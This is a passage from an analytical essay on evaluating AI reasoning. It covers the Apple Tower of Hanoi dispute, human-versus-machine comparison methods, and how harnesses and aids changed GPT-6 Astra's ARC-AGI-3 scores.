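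A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of why it did something. Marcus cites work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati showing that this text doesn't always match what the model does. R1 might have failed at ten discs even if it had never written that the task was impossible. Goedecke looked only at R1's reasoning, and he acknowledges that the other puzzles are the best objection to his argument. One of them takes only 11 moves, so a reluctance to write out a thousand moves can't explain a failure on it.

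Still, Bryan and Goedecke's explanation casts doubt on the Apple team's claim that falling effort suggests a "fundamental" limit. If training taught the models to keep their answers short, different training could teach them to persist. Goedecke expects it would, but neither he nor Bryan tested this, and the Apple results are compatible with both explanations.

### Knowing the method and carrying it out

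Goedecke wasn't surprised that adding the method to the prompt didn't help, because the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and websites and the models already knew it. The Apple researchers answer that Checkers Jumping is less familiar and that supplying a method didn't help there either.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because the method supplied for Checkers Jumping is to try every possible move and back out of dead ends. The model still has to do the search, so having the method probably wouldn't help much. The Tower of Hanoi method determines every move, which makes it a much better test of whether models can follow a procedure.

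Lawsen's paper uses another way to separate knowing the method from carrying it out. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. But the result is easy to believe, since the program is only a few lines long and the models had probably seen many copies of it.

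Shojaee and colleagues reply that this is why they didn't allow code. They compare their test to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to know whether the students understand the method. Marcus uses the same comparison, and adds that a model that copies a known program may be stuck when the problem is new. He also counts the programs as support for his view that AI should combine neural networks with traditional software.

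Writing the program and listing the moves test different abilities. A model that writes the program has stated a complete procedure, which is more than de Prony's workers could have done with the formula for a logarithm. But it hasn't shown that it can carry out the procedure, because a computer does that part. Likewise, the models that failed to list the moves correctly may still have known how to solve the puzzle.

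### The boat that was too small

In River Crossing, the Apple team used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. Lawsen points out that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size, so the team had counted models as failing puzzles that have no solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and repeat the experiment with solvable puzzles, running Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at each size. The model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes about 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

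The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. One actor and their agent can stay in the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time. Nobody is ever without their own agent, and the same two steps repeat until everyone has crossed:

```
Crossings to the far bank    99
Return trips                 98
Total                       197
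```

The solver doesn't have to search and only has to remember which pair is next. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are very few solutions and no simple pattern, so this puzzle is much harder even though it takes fewer moves. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen also argued.

The Apple researchers dropped the impossible puzzles from their revised version. They say their conclusion still holds because the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle. This is true of the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size the Apple team used for two and three pairs. So at least this part of the failure was specific to particular models rather than general to language models.

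### How people do

Goedecke suggests that the people mocking the models should try writing out every move for ten discs with pen and paper. He says many would fail, but nobody would conclude that they can't reason. Neither side tested people on the puzzle. Marcus gives no figures for his claim that many people make mistakes with eight discs, and the Apple study had no human participants.

People can solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Freiberger (2012), in *The Tower of Hanoi*, notes that the original puzzle had eight, and at one move a second the solution takes just over four minutes. But beginners find even small versions awkward, as Zhang and Norman's students did with three objects. In experiments with four and five discs, people were more likely to finish when they could move the discs on a screen than when they had to imagine them. *Self-Explanations and Thinking Aloud in the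 Tower of Hanoi Problem* reports that the difficulty disappears with enough practice.

A person with a wooden puzzle also has an advantage that the models lacked, because the discs show the current position. The models had to keep track of it in their text. A fair comparison would give people only paper, as Goedecke proposes.

If a person can reason and still make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves, a model's mistake doesn't prove that it can't reason. Marcus's complaint is a practical one about what people can rely on a machine to do, so it stands whether or not people would fail too. He points out that a user who sees a model succeed with six discs may think it has mastered the puzzle, and has no warning that it will fail with eight.

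### Asking for a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the previous answer had reached. They ran ten trials at every size from three to ten discs, and the model still failed consistently with about eight discs or more.

In another test, two copies of the model took turns, with a shared record of the moves. The pair did even worse, and began to struggle with only four discs. They rarely broke the rules, but often moved the same discs back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

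These results rule out the output limit as the main explanation, at least for this model. They also count somewhat against Goedecke's explanation, because the model wrote less reasoning per request once the puzzles became too hard, even though no request required a long list. But the size of the whole puzzle was still visible to it, so this doesn't refute him.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the structure of the larger puzzles causes the failures. But splitting 255 moves into short requests doesn't reduce the number of moves the model has to get right. A small error rate per move would produce much the same failures whether the model wrote the moves in one answer or in fifty.

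MAKER, the system that solved the puzzle with 20 discs, shows how much the error rate can change. It also generated the solution a little at a time, but it used a different method. The recursive method requires the solver to keep track of several unfinished tasks. To move eight discs, it must first move seven, and to move seven, six, with the pegs changing roles each time. MAKER's two rules require only the current position and the previous move. MAKER's small model made an error in about one move in 1,000, a rate at which it would solve the eight-disc puzzle about 77% of the time even without voting.

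So language models can get past eight discs, where their performance collapsed, if they have a procedure and external memory. The software around the model helped a great deal, though, and Marcus could fairly say that this is the combination of neural networks and ordinary software he has been recommending.

Newer models can also carry out long procedures in a single response. In Mohsenvand's multiplication tests, the strongest ones did so with half as many tokens available as Apple's models had. The largest problems multiplied two 20-digit numbers, which takes 400 single-digit products by the school method, plus the additions. These results show that written reasoning has no general limit of one or two hundred steps. They don't show that the models would solve the Tower of Hanoi, because models have seen far more arithmetic than disc puzzles.

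Nobody in the dispute tested whether the form of the procedure was the main problem. Apple's team supplied the recursive method and asked for the whole solution at once, while MAKER supplied two simple rules and required one move at a time. Giving the models Apple tested those two rules and having them write down the position after every move would show how much of the failure came from the models and how much from the method.

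## What aided and unaided scores measure

Much of the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was about what a failed test shows. Alan Turing had met the same difficulty decades earlier. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

### A test that a person would fail

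Turing saw that his imitation game might be unfair to the machine. If a man tried to pass as a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine might likewise fail to pass as a person because it thinks in some way "which is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine does pass. So failing the game is not good evidence that a machine can't think, although passing it is evidence that it can.

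Turing chose his test's conditions to exclude irrelevant weaknesses. Typed messages hide the machine's appearance and voice, and he saw no point in penalising a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The test still included arithmetic. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for 34,957 + 70,764 and gets the answer 105,621 after about thirty seconds. The correct sum is 105,721; the answer is missing a carry. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, which he may have put there on purpose.

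Later in the paper, Turing describes a human calculator with a book of rules and unlimited paper. This person may also use a desk calculating machine, but Turing adds that "this is not important". He is right about which results the person can reach, but the desk machine matters a great deal if we want to measure how well the person multiplies.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists commonly analyze failures like these by distinguishing competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020) applies it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". People also get lost in sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they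 know the grammar. But someone who speaks only English lacks the knowledge to understand Mandarin, and a better working memory wouldn't help.

A researcher can find out which kind of failure it is by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists gave them a test that requires only looking, and the babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects with support. The second test confirmed the failure for a chimpanzee called Nim. His teachers used sign language in case his vocal tract was the obstacle to speech, but he learned only some words and short phrases and never the grammar.

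Firestone takes three rules for comparing people and machines from experiments on image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes too small for people to see can make a program take a cat for a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program, the changes that still fooled it also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs labelled meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos. People who had to choose from a few of the program's labels agreed with it more often than chance.
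- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People recognise a fragment of a picture until it shrinks to a critical size, then suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse gradually, but only on fragments chosen for people. On fragments chosen for programs, they failed suddenly too.

Some differences remain. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. These networks are old, so the result illustrates the method better than it shows the limits of current systems.

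Comparisons can also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's word for scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Readers who assumed that people would have solved the Apple study's larger puzzles may have made this mistake.

### One model and two harnesses

In September 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on the ARC-AGI-3 test, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

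ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level that a system completes, apart from a small bonus for beating the baseline, its score is

(human baseline ÷ actions the system took)²

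The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Levels it doesn't complete count as zero, and later levels carry more weight. A system could get Astra's score of 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by playing some games perfectly and failing others, so the score doesn't mean that Astra completed 62.7% of the games.

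The two harnesses kept different information available to the model. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward notes it had chosen to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations preserved the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarised the conversation when it grew too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution off unless it states otherwise. Both harnesses let the model keep written notes, so neither condition is unaided in the sense of answering immediately.

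ARC Prize ran each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons. The costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
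| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline figures come from different rows. When both are run at "max" effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. ARC Prize's policy is to report a single run, so differences of a point or two among the Provider Adapter scores probably mean nothing.

OpenAI had complained two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. At one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 pictures of the grid.

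Astra was in a similar position to Turing's person who leaves the desk after every step, but it had to decide what to write in its notes while it was still working out the game. Its notes were often good. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, what they are carrying and the direction they are facing. But the lower score suggests that important information was missing from the notes or was lost later.

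Retained reasoning can't easily explain the whole gap. The adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little private reasoning to retain. Compaction, or some other difference in what stayed in the conversation, presumably accounts for much of the increase. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately.

### What each figure supports

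ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra scored 62.7% on this harness, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are good evidence that Astra is much better at these games than either of the other two models.

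Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, so both the model and the harness differed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW had printed the same comparison.

Another mismatched comparison had appeared in July, when The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% against Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol played the 25 public games with OpenAI's memory settings, while official scores like Opus 5's come from the standard setup and a separate set of 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the web. It isn't clear which set is easier, since ARC Prize named the public set in its April paper and the private set in its later testing policy.

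Testing every model through the same interface can still put some at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than others. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, partly accepted this in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but called general settings fair if they are "available to all API users". He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates a parity problem, but he would tolerate it if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

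The 99.9% score supports the claim that Astra and OpenAI's memory management together can learn nearly all of these games as efficiently as the human baseline. The score also shows that the lower score didn't come from an inability to work out the rules. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this human parity on its measure of efficiency, but says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

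Neither harness reproduces the conditions under which people played. The human players had no scratch pad, while even the Standard harness in effect provides one. But they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which the Standard harness partly prevents, so the Provider Adapter is closer to how people played in that respect.

A score of 100% against the human baseline is far above what an ordinary person would get. ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of about ten players finished it, and each level's baseline leaves out the players who didn't complete that level. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

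### What doesn't follow from a score

Other results from 2026 show how much one model's score can depend on its aids. These come from the ARC-AGI-3 paper and OpenAI's July report:

| Model and games | Standard setup | With more aids | Aids added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, a version of game TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% | A harness from Duke University that lets the model run Python code on its history |
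| Claude Opus 4.6, game BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% | The same harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and compaction |

A model's failure without aids doesn't show that it would fail with them. Before the Duke result, someone could have taken Opus 4.6's 0% on TR87 as proof that it couldn't play the game.

The 0% on BP35 shows only that one harness didn't help. Another might have. TNW reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia, but doesn't say whether both results came from the same games. Adding aids can also hurt performance, as written reasoning did for a very small model in Mohsenvand's arithmetic tests.

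A high score with aids doesn't show who or what produced the success. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made, which takes no intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a harness called Tycho, whose makers report 100% on the same games. Tycho's language model plays each game and can have a second component build a program that simulates the game. The two harnesses have the same score, so readers need a description of how they work to know that only Tycho has learned something.

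Researchers can partly separate the effects of the model and the harness by changing one at a time. With the harness fixed, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the official score by about 55 points. With Astra fixed at maximum effort, changing the harness added about 36. The harness would not necessarily add as much for another model, because memory helps more when a model has something useful to store. Similar memory features added only 25 points for Sol, though on different games.

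A model can also make its own tools. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, in a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own programs for each game. For a maze with moving guards, these included a route finder, a model of the patrols and a check that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize correctly describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But Astra built most of those tools, so it deserves more of the credit than the model does in Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, where a person designed the grid and the procedures.

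### Reasons to test without aids

Aids may not always be available. A company may run a model without code execution for security reasons, or may need an answer before the model has time to write out its reasoning. Aids can also take a lot of computation, as LEAD did on Checkers Jumping. In Astra's case, though, the aid saved computation. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter was about 3.7 times faster and used half as many tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work the game out again at every move.

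Unaided tests also help locate weaknesses that a tool would hide. Bai and colleagues, for example, looked at which digits their small transformers got wrong. OpenAI says it found the two memory settings after ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5's failures led it to look more closely at how its models played. If everyone had tested only with the best available harness, the problem might have gone unnoticed.

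ARC Prize's main reason was to keep human ingenuity out of the score. A designer who knows the games can put strategies into the harness, and the score then partly measures the designer. ARC Prize argued in the April paper that specially built harnesses don't transfer to games their builders haven't seen, but its own example only partly supports this. The researchers it hired had worked from three other games, so the 97.1% on TR87 was a success on an unfamiliar game.

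What counts as "without aids" also changes over time. The April paper notes that written reasoning began as a technique outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. It predicts that the companies will build the best ideas from harnesses into their products in the same way. A test of "the model alone" in 2026 may therefore include methods that would have counted as aids in 2022.

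### Reasons to test with them

People mostly use these systems with aids, so aided tests are closer to ordinary use. OpenAI makes this argument for its own settings, which it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. It has an obvious interest in higher scores, but a score from a harness that discards the model's reasoning is of little use to someone who wants to know what Codex will do.

The stronger reason applies when we want to know what a system could do at its best. Researchers try to find this out through capability elicitation, which means varying the prompts, memory, tools and amount of reasoning, and sometimes adding training, to bring out abilities that a plain test misses. This matters most for dangerous abilities. If a model fails to break into a computer network during a simple test, its developer may release it, and someone else may then add the tools that make it succeed.

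In elicitation, one genuine success shows that the model can do the task with the aids it was given, but no number of failures rules out that other aids would work. A careful negative result therefore reflects how hard the evaluators tried, and is of little use unless they describe what they tried.

Sometimes the obstacle is the form of the task rather than memory or tools. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, much as Firestone's third rule recommends. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The rewriting removed some of the spatial reasoning, so the new games may simply be easier. ARC Prize had argued that the picture format isn't what limits models, because Opus 4.6 could solve TR87 in that format with the right harness. But the format could still hurt performance on other games.

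Trying many settings also makes it tempting to report only the best score. TNW cites Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call it "benchmaxxing" when companies rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves. Rerunning a test this way is reasonable for finding out whether a model has an ability, but the best score exaggerates what a user will typically get. Readers also need the number of attempts and the other scores, which ARC Prize provides in its table of twelve runs.

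### Matching the test to the question

The people in a comparison need the same scrutiny as the machines. *VISTA* (2026) uses human results from three tests, each of which gave people quite different conditions:

| Test | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten per game | A prompt to stop after 20 minutes on a game, and a hard limit of 30 |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Two minutes per game |
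| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | All 388 questions |

A system that reaches "human level" on AI GameStore matches what a typical person achieves in two minutes, though that person might do far better with twenty minutes.

Spending also differed between the players and Astra. ARC Prize paid its players $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, which came to about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's runs cost about $475 per game for the 62.7% score and $342 for the 99.9% score, averaged over 55 games. Nobody knows how the players would have done with $342 worth of time, paper and practice on each game.

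The right conditions depend on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | Conditions for the system | What to report | Conditions for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does its own processing fail? | Answering at once, without notes or tools | Accuracy at each problem size, and the kinds of error | Mental work with a short time limit and no paper |
| Does written working make up for the weakness? | The same problems with and without written reasoning | Both scores, and the tokens used | The same problems with and without paper, and the time taken |
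| Which of two models is better? | The same tasks and interface, then each maker's recommended settings | Both pairs of scores, with settings and costs | None needed |
| Can it find its own aids? | New tasks, with general tools that the prompt doesn't mention | Everything the testers supplied, and everything the model made | The same materials and no advice about method |
| What could it do at its best? | The best aids anyone can find, with a large budget | Every set of aids tried, who built them, and the number of attempts | Skilled people with computers, ample time and good pay |
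| What will a user get? | The product as sold, at a normal price | Success rate, cost, time, and errors that give no warning | People who do the job now, with their usual tools, deadlines and pay |
| Does it match people? | Memory, aids, time and attempts as close to the human conditions as possible | Any differences that remain | How the testers chose them, their aids, time limit and pay, and how many failed |
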